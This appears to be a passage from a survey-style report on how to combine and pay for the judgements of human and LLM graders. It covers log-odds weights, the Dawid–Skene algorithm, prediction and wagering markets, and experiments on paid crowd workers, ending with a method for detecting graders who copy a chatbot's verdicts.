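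On a question with two possible answers, the vote of a grader who is right with probability p can be given the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that these weights are optimal when graders' errors are independent and the payer knows how accurate each grader is. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to questions with K possible answers, for which the weight is ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). With four options, a grader who is right only 40% of the time still has a positive weight, because a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

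A single accuracy figure can be misleading, however. The lazy grader in the running example approves everything and is right 60% of the time, which would give a weight of 0.41, but these approvals carry no information. The payer can fix this by measuring accuracy separately on acceptable and unacceptable answers. The lazy grader is equally likely to approve both kinds, so the factor is 1 and the weight is 0. If graders choose the better of two answers, the payer can instead shuffle the order, so that a grader who always picks the first is right only half the time.

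The payer also has to estimate each grader's accuracy from limited data. A grader who gets all ten golden questions right has an estimated accuracy of 100%, and so an infinite weight. The payer can avoid this by adding one right answer and one wrong answer to every grader's record, which changes this grader's estimated accuracy to 11 out of 12 and the weight to 2.40.

### Estimating accuracy without right answers

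A payer with no golden questions can estimate accuracy from the reports themselves. The best-known method is an algorithm that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It alternates between estimating the right verdicts and estimating the graders' accuracy. Suppose five graders, A to E, report whether six answers are acceptable:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
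| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A simplified version of the algorithm works like this:

1. Treat the majority verdicts as provisionally right.
2. Estimate each grader's accuracy from these verdicts. A and B match five of the six, or 83%. C, D and E each match four, or 67%.
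3. Recalculate the verdicts using log-odds weights. A and B now have weights of 1.61 each, and the others have 0.69 each. On answer 6, the two rejections outweigh the three approvals by 3.22 to 2.08, so the answer is 76% likely to be unacceptable.
4. Estimate accuracy again, taking this uncertainty into account. Approving answer 6, for example, now counts as 0.76 of an error. The estimates for A and B rise to 93%, and those for the others fall to between 53% and 55%.
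5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing. In this example, they settle at 100% for A and B and 50% for the others.

The algorithm therefore overturns the majority on answer 6. The full version also estimates the share of acceptable answers and gives each grader separate error rates for acceptable and unacceptable answers.

The reports would fit equally well if every verdict were reversed and A and B were always wrong. Starting from the majority verdicts rules this out in practice, but only if most graders are right more often than not. The algorithm also assumes that graders' errors are independent. When Kohli applied it to nine LLM judges, whose errors are correlated, its verdicts were right 70.7% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. On another set, the figures were 89.5% for the algorithm and 88.7% for the majority.

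### The "surprisingly popular" verdict

Prelec and colleagues proposed a rule in 2017 for cases where most graders make the same mistake and only a minority are right. Each grader gives a verdict and also predicts how many of the others will give each verdict. The payer then chooses the verdict that is more popular than the graders predicted.

Suppose some answers cite sources that are hard to check. Of these answers, 60% are acceptable, and 95% of graders approve each one. The other 40% cite sources that don't exist, but 70% of graders approve each one because it looks convincing. A majority vote therefore approves every answer.

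Graders who approve one of the unacceptable answers expect 87% of the others to do the same. Those who reject it have noticed the problem but know that many people won't, so they expect 75% to approve. The average prediction is about 83%, but only 70% of graders approve. "Unacceptable" is more popular than predicted, so the payer rejects the answer.

The rule works because the graders are unsure whether the answer is acceptable, so their predictions fall between the 95% approval an acceptable answer would get and the 70% an unacceptable one would get. Actual approval is therefore above the average prediction if the answer is acceptable and below it if not. The Bayesian Truth Serum, Prelec's earlier payment rule, rewards graders for verdicts that are more common than the graders predicted, for a similar reason.

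Ai and colleagues prove that, with a limited number of language models as graders, the rule gives the right answer no more of an advantage, on average, than a majority vote does. They estimate the predictions from correlations between the models' answers instead of asking the models for them. They suggest that the rule has less to correct because language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds. But their main analysis also assumes that the models' errors are independent and that each model does at least as well as chance, which largely excludes the shared mistakes that the rule is meant to correct. They propose an inverse version of the rule, which did better than majority voting in their experiments.

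### Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is how many fully independent graders would carry as much information as a given panel. To calculate it, suppose that each grader's error has variance v and that the errors of any two graders have a correlation of φ. The average error of k graders then has a variance of v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, while the average error of n independent graders has a variance of v/n. These are equal when

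n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Each grader counts as a full vote if φ is 0, and the whole panel counts as one vote if φ is 1. Kohli measured an average φ of 0.39 for the nine LLM judges on the first set of questions. If two graders are each wrong on 20% of items, this correlation means both are wrong on about 10% of items, instead of the 4% expected from independent errors. The table shows how this correlation affects panels of different sizes.

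| Graders on the panel | Effective votes when φ is 0.39 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 2.6 |

As the number of graders k grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/φ, so a panel with this correlation is never equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent votes. Finding graders who make different mistakes helps more than adding similar ones. If φ fell to 0.20, a panel of nine would be equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

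The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority vote, but it fits the earlier example of misleading answers quite well. There, φ is about 0.32, which limits any panel to 3.2 effective votes. Three independent graders would be right 89.6% of the time, close to the panel's 90% limit.

A payer can also give less weight to graders who tend to make the same errors. Suppose graders A, B and C are equally accurate, the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and C's errors are independent of theirs. The most precise weighted average gives C about 49% of the weight and A and B about 26% each. However, the payer has to estimate the correlations, and mistakes in the estimates can make the result worse. When Kohli tried such weights, they closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one dataset but did worse than a simple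 majority on another. More stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap.

None of these weights can remove a slant that all the graders share, and neither can a median.

### How pay affects the combined verdict

Rules that pay graders for agreeing also give them a reason to copy each other. In the running example, two careful graders agree on 68% of answers. If the second copies the first, they agree on all of them, and the second does no work. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but it still pays more for copying. It pays an average of 0.173 per answer to two careful graders and 0.493 to a grader and a copier.

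Copying makes a panel much less accurate, even if graders copy only some of the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. Suppose nine graders are each right 80% of the time, and each of the other eight copies the ninth on a random half of the answers. The panel is then equivalent to about 2.6 independent graders, and its majority is right 83.4% of the time, compared with 98% if none of them copied.

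The damage is worse if the payer uses agreement to estimate accuracy. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) studies log-odds weights set in this way, by judges who infer each expert's competence from how often they expect to agree. To see how such estimates can go wrong, suppose that two independent graders are right with probabilities a and b. They agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which means that

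2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

With three graders, the payer has three equations of this kind and can solve them for the three accuracies. If every pair agrees on 68% of answers, the left-hand side of each equation is 0.36, so each grader must be right 80% of the time.

Now suppose B copies A. They agree on every answer, and each agrees with C on 68% of answers. If graders are assumed to do better than chance, the only solution is that A and B are right 100% of the time and C is right 68% of the time. In reality, all three graders' reports are right 80% of the time. Log-odds weights based on these estimates would let A and B decide every verdict. If the payer also uses the estimates to decide who gets more work or higher pay, C has a reason to start copying too.

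The Dawid–Skene algorithm also treats copied reports as independent judgements. In the table of five graders, A and B gave identical reports, and the algorithm estimated their accuracies at 100%. If B had copied A, only four graders would have judged answer 6 for themselves, and three of them would have approved it. Bittensor's penalty for departing from the consensus gives validators a similar reason to copy.

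A payer can make copying harder by keeping reports secret until they are all in, although graders can still rely on the same low-effort signal. Estimating accuracy from questions with known answers is safer, because a copier gets credit only for correct answers.

### Markets that pay for improving a forecast

Another way to discourage copying is to show graders the earlier reports and pay them only for improving on them. The logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2003, does this. Graders take turns to update a shared forecast. When the outcome is known, a grader who changed its probability from q to q′ receives

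β ln(q′ / q),

where β is an amount of money that the payer chooses. A grader who leaves the forecast unchanged receives nothing.

Suppose β is $10 and the forecast starts at 60%, the share of answers in the running example that are acceptable. Three careful graders then look at an answer:

| Grader's signal | Change in forecast | Pay if acceptable | Pay if unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: "acceptable" | 60% to 85.7% | $3.57 | −$10.30 |
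| Second: "acceptable" | 85.7% to 96% | $1.13 | −$12.73 |
| Third: "unacceptable" | 96% to 85.7% | −$1.13 | $12.73 |
| Total | 60% to 85.7% | $3.57 | −$10.30 |

Each grader maximises their expected pay by reporting honestly, because the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. The market also combines the reports correctly. Its final forecast of 85.7% is the same as the one given by log-odds weights, but the payer doesn't need to know how accurate the graders are, because each grader takes their own accuracy into account when deciding how far to move the forecast.

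The payer's possible loss is limited. As Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence Markets*, the intermediate forecasts cancel out when the payments are summed, so the total depends only on the first and last forecasts. If the market starts with n equally likely outcomes, the payer can lose at most β ln n, which is $6.93 for two outcomes when β is $10. Starting one of the two outcomes at 60% instead raises the limit to $9.16.

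Later graders have less reason to take care. When β is 50 cents, reading the answer is worth about 9 cents on average to the first grader. Once the forecast has reached 96%, it is worth only 1.6 cents to the next grader, less than the 2 cents that care costs in the earlier examples.

Graders may also owe more money than they are willing to pay. To avoid collecting it afterwards, the payer can run the market by selling shares that pay $1 if a particular outcome happens. Graders then pay in advance, and the share prices serve as the forecast.

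Someone with a stake in the verdict can still bribe a grader to change the forecast. Suppose β is $10, the forecast is 27%, and the last grader privately agrees with it. Raising the forecast to 86% would cost that grader $8.71 on average, so a bribe larger than that would make the change worthwhile.

### Markets that settle themselves

A market of this kind needs an outcome to settle the payments. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the last grader's forecast instead. If the last grader gives the answer a 96% chance of being acceptable, the earlier graders receive 96% of what they would have earned if it were acceptable, plus 4% of what they would have earned if it were not. In the example above, the first grader would get $3.01.

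The last forecast is a reasonable substitute because the last grader has seen all the earlier ones. But under this rule a grader earns more when the last forecast is close to their own and close to certainty, so earlier graders may be tempted to push later ones towards a confident verdict. Srinivasan and colleagues show that the temptation disappears if enough graders with independent information report between that grader and the last one, because their reports outweigh the effect of any one lie. The number needed, k, is larger when each grader knows little.

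After each report, the market closes with a small probability, so graders can't know when they are close to the end. The last k graders get a fixed fee, since too few people reported after them, and everyone else is paid according to the last forecast. For example, if k is 5 and the payer wants about 20 graders on average besides the last 5, the market should close with probability 1/25 after each report. Each grader then has an 82% chance of being far enough from the end to be scored.

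Honest reporting is an equilibrium if graders are rational, care only about expected pay, start with the same beliefs and have signals that are independent given the true quality. If all graders repeat the same forecast regardless of what they see, everyone scores zero because nobody improves on that forecast, whereas a rule that paid for agreement alone would reward them.

Signals that take little effort to observe, such as an answer's length, are still a problem. If all the graders base their forecasts on length, the first one earns money for introducing this information and the others score nothing. The payer therefore loses little money but still gets a verdict based on length. A grader who reads the answer and moves the forecast away from that verdict will lose money if the others move it back. Srinivasan and colleagues recognise that signals may not be independent when effort and expertise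 vary, and call for experiments to test their design.

### A market that pays for evidence

Hossain and colleagues propose a market whose payouts depend on evidence instead of opinion. Their main example is deciding which of several language models is best at a task. Traders can forecast the winner, submit test questions with answers, or do both.

The market pays for evidence by lowering β as good evidence accumulates. A trader who lowers it from β to β′ and changes the probability of the eventual winner from q to q′ receives

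β′ ln q′ − β ln q.

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a trader who submits useful evidence without changing the forecast can't lose money. If two models each have a 50% chance of winning and the evidence lowers β from $10 to $9, the trader earns 69 cents whichever model wins. If the forecast gives one model a 90% chance, the trader earns 33 cents on average for the same evidence. Traders therefore earn the most for evidence when the forecast is least certain. The payer can still lose at most β ln n, where β is its starting value.

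The market closes after traders have submitted a set number of questions. Each model's score is the share of the questions it answers correctly, and a lottery that favours higher scores picks the winner. The lottery limits how much traders can gain by withholding questions that would hurt the model they have bet on. Suppose two models compete in a market that closes after 100 questions, five of which belong to one trader. With one setting of the lottery, this trader can shift either model's chance of winning by at most 5 percentage points. But with that setting, a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly beats one that answers 60% only about 65% of the time. Hossain and colleagues reply that a payer who wants to know which model is better can ignore the lottery and look at the scores.

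This guarantee covers traders who withhold evidence, but not those who make it up. Hossain and colleagues reject peer prediction for checking evidence because the checkers may have bets of their own. In their design, an LLM judge decides whether to accept each question. A trader who disagrees can put up a deposit and submit a written argument, which the judge then considers. If the judge changes its decision, the trader gets the deposit back with a small reward. Otherwise, the trader loses the deposit. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the design still depends on one judge. If the judge is biased towards a particular kind of answer, traders can profit by submitting questions that exploit the bias.

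### Wagers as weights

In a wagering mechanism, each grader reports a probability and bets an amount of money on it. The payer uses the bets as weights when averaging the reports. In an older version by Lambert and colleagues, a grader who bets w and scores s under a proper scoring rule receives

w × (s − the average score, weighted by the bets).

The winners' gains equal the losers' losses, so the mechanism costs the payer nothing. For example, suppose three graders each bet $1 and report probabilities of 0.857, 0.857 and 0.273 that an answer is acceptable. If it is, then under the quadratic rule the first two each gain about 17 cents and the third loses about 34 cents.

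Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) point out two weaknesses in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*. Graders do best to bet as much as possible if they expect to beat the average and nothing if they don't, so their bets don't show how large an advantage they expect. Graders may also do better by reporting dishonestly if seeing one another's reports would change their minds.

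Their alternative, WALLA, pays each grader

w × (s − b − cw),

where b is a benchmark based only on the other graders and c is a positive number that the payer chooses. Since a grader's own report affects only s, honesty is the best choice whatever the others do. If the grader expects to beat the benchmark by A, the expected payment is wA − cw², which is highest when w is A/(2c). A grader who expects three times the advantage therefore bets three times as much, and one who expects to do worse than the benchmark bets nothing.

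WALLA has two versions. In the first, the benchmark is the average of the other graders' scores, weighted by their bets. This allows someone who knows nothing about the answer to make a small profit. Suppose two other graders make equal bets and report 0.9 and 0.5. Their average quadratic score is 0.87 if the answer is acceptable and 0.47 if it isn't. A grader who reports 0.7, halfway between them, scores 0.91 or 0.51, beating the benchmark by 0.04 either way. The second version prevents this by using the score of the average report as the benchmark, but a grader may then gain when another grader's report improves. The payer can lose money under both versions, but never more than 1/(4c) per question under the quadratic rule, however many graders take part.

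Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four small language models, including two trained for medicine. They kept the models fixed and gave each one a small additional network, which learned from past payments how much to bet on each question. The table uses the first version of WALLA and shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions each method answered correctly. MedMCQA contains medical questions, MMLU covers many subjects, and ARC-Challenge contains science questions.

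| Questions | Plain average | Best single model | Centrally trained weights | WALLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 76.5 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 81.2 |
| MMLU | 85.2 | 87.2 | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 87.4 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 89.9 |

WALLA outperformed a plain average on all three and did nearly as well as a central system with access to every model's internal state. It beat the best single model only on the medical questions, but a payer might not know in advance which model was best.

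The advantage was larger when the models had different information. In one experiment, eight copies of the same model answered questions about medical research, and only one copy, chosen at random for each question, saw the relevant abstract. A plain average was right 67.2% of the time and WALLA was right 87.1% of the time, close to the 87.6% the model achieved when it always saw the abstract.

Giving more weight to confident models can fail badly when the best-informed model is less certain than the others. This happened often in a forecasting test with four copies of a model, because the extra evidence given to one copy showed that the outcome was hard to predict. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 is the worst, the combined forecasts had an average error of 44.0 when weighted by confidence, 33.0 with a plain average and 8.7 with WALLA.

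These experiments show that models can learn to bet more when they are likely to do well. They don't test whether the payments make graders honest, because the models' reports were fixed and only the bets could change. The average payment on MMLU was slightly negative for all four models, so graders might have left if they were free to. Like the other wagering mechanisms, WALLA needs a right answer or a later outcome to calculate the scores.

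## Experiments with paid human graders

The theory in the earlier sections assumes that graders understand how they are paid and choose whatever strategy earns them the most. Researchers have tested this assumption on paid workers, mostly from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, websites where people do small tasks for money. Few of these experiments involve AI outputs. Most use simpler tasks, such as finding spelling mistakes, for which researchers know the right answers and can measure how careful or honest people were.

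### Bonuses for accurate work

Ho and colleagues ran a series of randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk. In one, they invited 800 workers to say whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical. They divided the workers into four equal groups. The first earned 50 cents for the task and the second earned $1.50. The third accepted the task for 50 cents and then learned that they would get an extra $1 whatever they did. The fourth earned 50 cents, plus another $1 if they judged at least 80% of the pairs correctly.

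The fourth group got more pairs right than any other group (p < 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 200 times). Both groups guaranteed $1.50 also did better than the group paid 50 cents, although their pay did not depend on accuracy.

When an employer can refuse to pay for poor work, as in the model by Ho and colleagues, workers have more to lose if the pay is higher. A proofreading experiment with 1,000 workers supports this. Each worker looked for 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had inserted into an article. Among workers offered no bonus, those who were promised payment if they found at least one mistake found 1.5 fewer on average than those given no such promise.

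In the same experiment, a $1 bonus for finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found led people to find 1.3 more mistakes on average. Giving everyone the extra $1 had the same effect, but cost $1.50 per worker instead of 97 cents.

The bonus has to be large enough for people to notice. When Ho and colleagues varied it between 5 cents and $1, the smallest bonus made little difference, and workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar. Ho and colleagues use this to explain why Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) found weak effects for most of the fourteen incentive schemes they compared on Mechanical Turk. The accuracy bonuses in that earlier study were only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment. Of its four schemes that paid for performance, only the one that penalised workers for disagreeing with others gave results clearly different from the control group's.

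The size of the bonus mattered more than the pass mark, unless the pass mark was very high. Workers found about one more mistake than the control group whether they had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes others found, although the result for 25% could be due to chance (p = 0.082). Requiring 100% had no clear effect, perhaps because some workers gave up.

The wording of the target also mattered. There were 20 mistakes, so finding 25% of them meant finding five, but workers given the percentage found 1.9 more than those told to find five. Workers did not know the total, so those given the percentage may have aimed high to be safe. In the model by Liu and colleagues described earlier, graders reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass. A payer might be able to limit this by not revealing exactly how many golden questions a grader must get right.

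Bonuses did not help with every task. Among 220 workers who transcribed handwriting, those without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room for improvement. Another 400 workers transcribed recordings of people with heavy accents. Those without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, but bonuses for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% made no significant difference.

In both transcription tasks, people who took longer were no more accurate. In the proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest that a payer first run a small trial with fixed pay, and consider bonuses only if slower workers do better. This is a rough test, since the people who take longest may also be the most able.

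Checking a long AI answer for factual errors is probably like proofreading, in that a grader who spends longer will find more of them. Extra effort may help less when a grader is choosing between two replies that differ mainly in tone.

### A trial of golden questions

Liu and colleagues tested their golden questions on 90 people from Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of AI answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the other seven. The remaining 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

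The table shows how accurately people judged the other seven pairs.

| Type of golden question | People who got both right | People who got at least one wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The unmarked questions were better at identifying careful graders, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. The two differences are about 4 percentage points apart, or less than a third of one question per person. Liu and colleagues also chose the seven ordinary pairs to have fairly clear answers, so the results may not apply to harder comparisons.

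The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone work harder, because everyone could earn it. The people who passed may have been more careful or more able from the start.

### Players who learned to coordinate

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, which turned a simple version of the problem into a game on Mechanical Turk. The players play children who visit the same house on Halloween, and each secretly receives one sweet, either M&M's or gummy bears. Half of the houses give out M&M's 20% of the time, and the other half give them out 70% of the time. A clown then asks each child which sweet they got, and pays them according to their own claim and the claims of the others. The sweet corresponds to a grader's signal and the claim to a report.

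Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules under which honesty is an equilibrium, along with a flat payment. 1,988 people played 861 games of 20 or 30 rounds each. Players in the groups could see a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds but could not talk to them. Players received $1 plus their average reward per round, which ranged from 10 cents to $1.50.

| How players were paid | Reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | What happened |
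|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with one other player, with M&M's paying more | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| Compared with one other player, with both sweets paying the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears |
| Compared with three others, so that identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game ended with everyone being honest |
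| Compared with three others, so that identical claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game ended with everyone being honest |
| Flat payment | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the first two rules, at most 5% of games ended with everyone being honest. Players coordinated even when both sweets paid the same. Gummy bears made up 55% of all sweets, and some players wrote afterwards that they had used this to decide what to claim.

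The last two peer rules matter more for the theory because they removed the incentive for identical claims. Players stopped making them but didn't become honest. Under the third rule, more than half used a strategy close to choosing at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what was best. Under the fourth, about a quarter were always claiming M&M's by the end, although they earned little if everyone did so. Removing a profitable dishonest equilibrium may therefore not be enough to make people choose the honest one.

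The comparison with flat pay has several weaknesses. Players on flat pay had no partners to coordinate with. Gao and colleagues ran the five versions one after another instead of assigning people to them at random. The instructions said players could claim either sweet, and repeated rounds with the same partners gave them time to learn.

Most importantly, being honest took no effort. A player only had to look at the sweet and name it, so players on flat pay could not save effort by answering dishonestly. Flat pay may do much worse when graders have to read a long answer to judge it. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be more suitable when honesty takes much more effort than strategic reporting.

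### Telling people that honesty pays

Experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum have had more encouraging results. Lehmann describes five trials by Weaver and Prelec (2013) in which people read a list of names and terms and said which ones they recognised. The researchers had made up some of the items, so anyone who claimed to recognise those was wrong. They paid some participants a flat amount and others according to the serum's formula, which rewards answers that are more common than people predict.

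People paid by the formula claimed to recognise fewer made-up items. In some of the trials, the researchers also paid a small amount for every item a person claimed to know, which gave people a reason to lie. People who weren't paid by the formula then claimed to know significantly more made-up items, but the extra payment had almost no effect on those who were.

Another trial asked people how much of their earnings they would give to charity. People who had to give the money donated 44% on average, while those who only had to say what they would give said 77%, or 47% when the serum was used.

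However, in four of the five trials, the researchers did not explain the formula to participants and only told them that they would earn the most by answering honestly. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and notes that most other experiments on the serum used it too. These experiments test whether people believe the message, and would probably have had the same results with a different payment formula.

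Telling people that an algorithm can detect honest answers usually helps. In an experiment by Frank and colleagues (2017), people tossed coins and rolled dice in private and earned more for reporting heads or high numbers. Telling them this reduced the exaggeration. Showing them their scores after each report had little further effect.

Shaw, Horton and Chen also tried the message, and Lehmann notes that it led to more accurate grading than paying by a proper scoring rule. In a study by Barrage and Lee (2010), 40% of students voted to donate to a public cause when the donation was real, and 81% said they would when it was hypothetical. The message lowered the second figure to 66%, but so did warning students that people tend to overstate their generosity.

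The third trial by Weaver and Prelec left out the message. Participants saw their score change after each answer, and they claimed to know fewer made-up items as the survey went on. This is some evidence that people can learn to be honest from the formula itself.

A payer who relies on the message must also consider whether it is true. Honesty pays the most under the serum only if the other graders are honest and the formula's assumptions hold. Lehmann gives the example of a survey in which experts predicted energy prices. Those who expected the price of oil in Australia to rise by 11% to 25%, or by at least 51%, got high scores, while those who expected a rise between these two ranges got negative scores. Professional graders who work for months and compare their earnings might notice results like this and stop believing the message.

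### What a review of 25 rules found

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 rules for paying people when nobody can check their answers, and concluded that there is not yet enough evidence to recommend using them in science, policy or business. Researchers have tested only a few of the rules on people, and the tests often have serious flaws. He thinks the main reason is that the rules are too complicated. If people don't understand how their answers affect their pay, the rules can't give them a reason to be honest. He recommends developing simpler rules and testing them in larger experiments.

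In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, players who could see exactly what each claim would earn used that information to find dishonest strategies that paid more. Weaver and Prelec's participants, who could not see the payment formula, were more honest, but mainly because they trusted what the researchers told them.

In one of the better tests, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) explained the payments fully and still got a good result. They asked people to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles the researchers had chosen. Before guessing, people could draw marbles from the chosen box, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. One group received flat pay, another bet on whether their guess was right, and a third made bets that depended on other people's answers, a method called peer betting.

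Those who bet on the right answer did the most extra tasks, followed by the peer betting group and then those on flat pay. The peer betting group did significantly more than those on flat pay. The extra draws also made their guesses more accurate. Nobody told participants that honesty would pay, so such a message cannot explain the result. Unlike the Halloween game, the experiment also measured effort.

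Lehmann also reports that peer betting made people more willing to admit to breaking safety guidance on infectious disease. But participants in that study said they understood the task less well, and a very similar rule had no effect on honesty in a separate experiment.

Two studies tested the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching a rare report. Participants were told its basic features beforehand. In one study, students graded each other's work, and in the other, online workers answered a survey. Data quality improved slightly but significantly in both.

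Researchers have also compared peer-based rules with markets that pay according to real outcomes. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) reports similar performance from peer prediction and prediction markets on a website for online polls. In a 2020 experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, people traded on the share of black balls in an urn. Markets that paid according to their own closing price were as accurate as those that paid according to the true share. But few participants passed a comprehension test on the rules, so many may not have known which kind of market they were in.

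### Scoring people against skilled forecasters

Comparing graders with experts instead of with one another makes it harder for the graders to coordinate. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a method for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent. They divide skilled forecasters into two teams and pay each forecaster for how closely they predict the other team's median forecast.

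Like other rules that pay for agreement, this one has equilibria in which nobody makes an effort. Karger and colleagues give an example in which forecasters win a prize only if all their answers match. If one forecaster always does careful research and the others know this, the others have to do the same to win. The argument depends on careful people arriving at the same answer.

Forecasters may also ignore information that they think the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that this is less likely with large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that none of them does is about 0.5%.

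In one experiment, 1,284 people recruited through Prolific were randomly assigned to one of three groups for ten forecasting tasks. The first group had no incentive to be accurate. The second was scored against what happened. The third was scored against the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests.

Both scored groups were more accurate than the group without an incentive. People scored against the superforecasters were slightly less accurate than those scored against outcomes, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Lehmann adds that they spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as those scored against outcomes.

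Lehmann points out that this experiment did not test the full method, in which two similar groups predict each other. The participants could not coordinate with the superforecasters, and probably assumed that the superforecasters' predictions would be close to the truth. The experiment is therefore better evidence for scoring ordinary graders against a small expert panel. A payer could do this for AI outputs that have no known right answer, but the graders could then earn more by matching any bias the experts shared.

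In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of superforecasters to predict each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams reached similar conclusions. The study shows that the method is practical, but not that its estimates were right, because nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that governments did not choose.

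### Graders who pass on an AI's opinion

A grader can save time by submitting a chatbot's answer instead of their own. (The section on networks and platforms covers press reports of this.) *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarising task. Software that looks for signs of AI in writing doesn't help when graders only pick one of two answers.

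An AI's opinion is a cheap signal, and most peer prediction rules would reward graders for sharing it. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by paying graders only for agreement that an AI's answers cannot explain. Their method has three steps:

1. The payer asks a language model to judge the same items as the graders.
2. The payer sorts the items by the model's answer, for example into those it approved and those it rejected.
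3. Within each group, the payer counts how often two graders agree on the same item and subtracts how often they agree on different items.

If two graders copy the same model and the model always gives the same answers, they will approve everything in the first group and reject everything in the second. They then agree as often on different items as on the same item, so they score zero. Careful graders still agree more often on the same item than on different ones, because they notice good and bad points that the model missed.

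The running example shows how much this depends on the model's consistency. Suppose the model's usual verdict is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the careful graders'. The table compares average scores when the payer and both copiers use the same model.

| Consistency of the model | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule: both careful | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule: both copy | New method: both careful | New method: both copy |
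|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives its usual verdict | 0.173 | 0.493 | 0.112 | 0 |
| Departs from it at random 10% of the time | 0.173 | 0.315 | 0.134 | 0.115 |

In the second row, the payer's copy of the model no longer accounts for everything the two copiers have in common. Careful graders still earn slightly more, but the difference might not compensate them for the effort of reading.

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first covers every kind of cheating, including when graders blend their own judgement with the AI's. It requires that a copier's answers have almost no remaining connection with the truth or with other copiers' answers once the payer accounts for its own model's answers.

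The second guarantee covers only graders who cheat in a simpler way, judging some items honestly and copying the AI or guessing on the rest. It holds only if honest graders have more in common with one another, beyond what the payer's model explains, than copiers have with each other or with honest graders.

Zhang and colleagues checked these assumptions on two sets of human judgements. In one, Mechanical Turk workers labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people from Prolific compared pairs of AI answers to 10,461 prompts. Zhang's team then had five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judge the same items.

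The assumption behind the first guarantee generally failed, because separate answers from the same model remained related. The weaker assumption generally held when the payer used the same model as the copiers. In the comparisons of AI answers, GPT-4's judgements had more in common with a human expert's than two experts' judgements had with each other. This reversed once the researchers accounted for a second set of GPT-4 answers. A payer who doesn't know which model graders use may not have this protection.

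To test how well the method catches cheats, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the workers in the data with simulated ones. Up to 20% copied a language model, up to 20% answered at random and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat when the copiers and the payer both used GPT-4. Scoring workers at random would give 0.5.

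| What workers judged | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene algorithm | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Which AI answer is better | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

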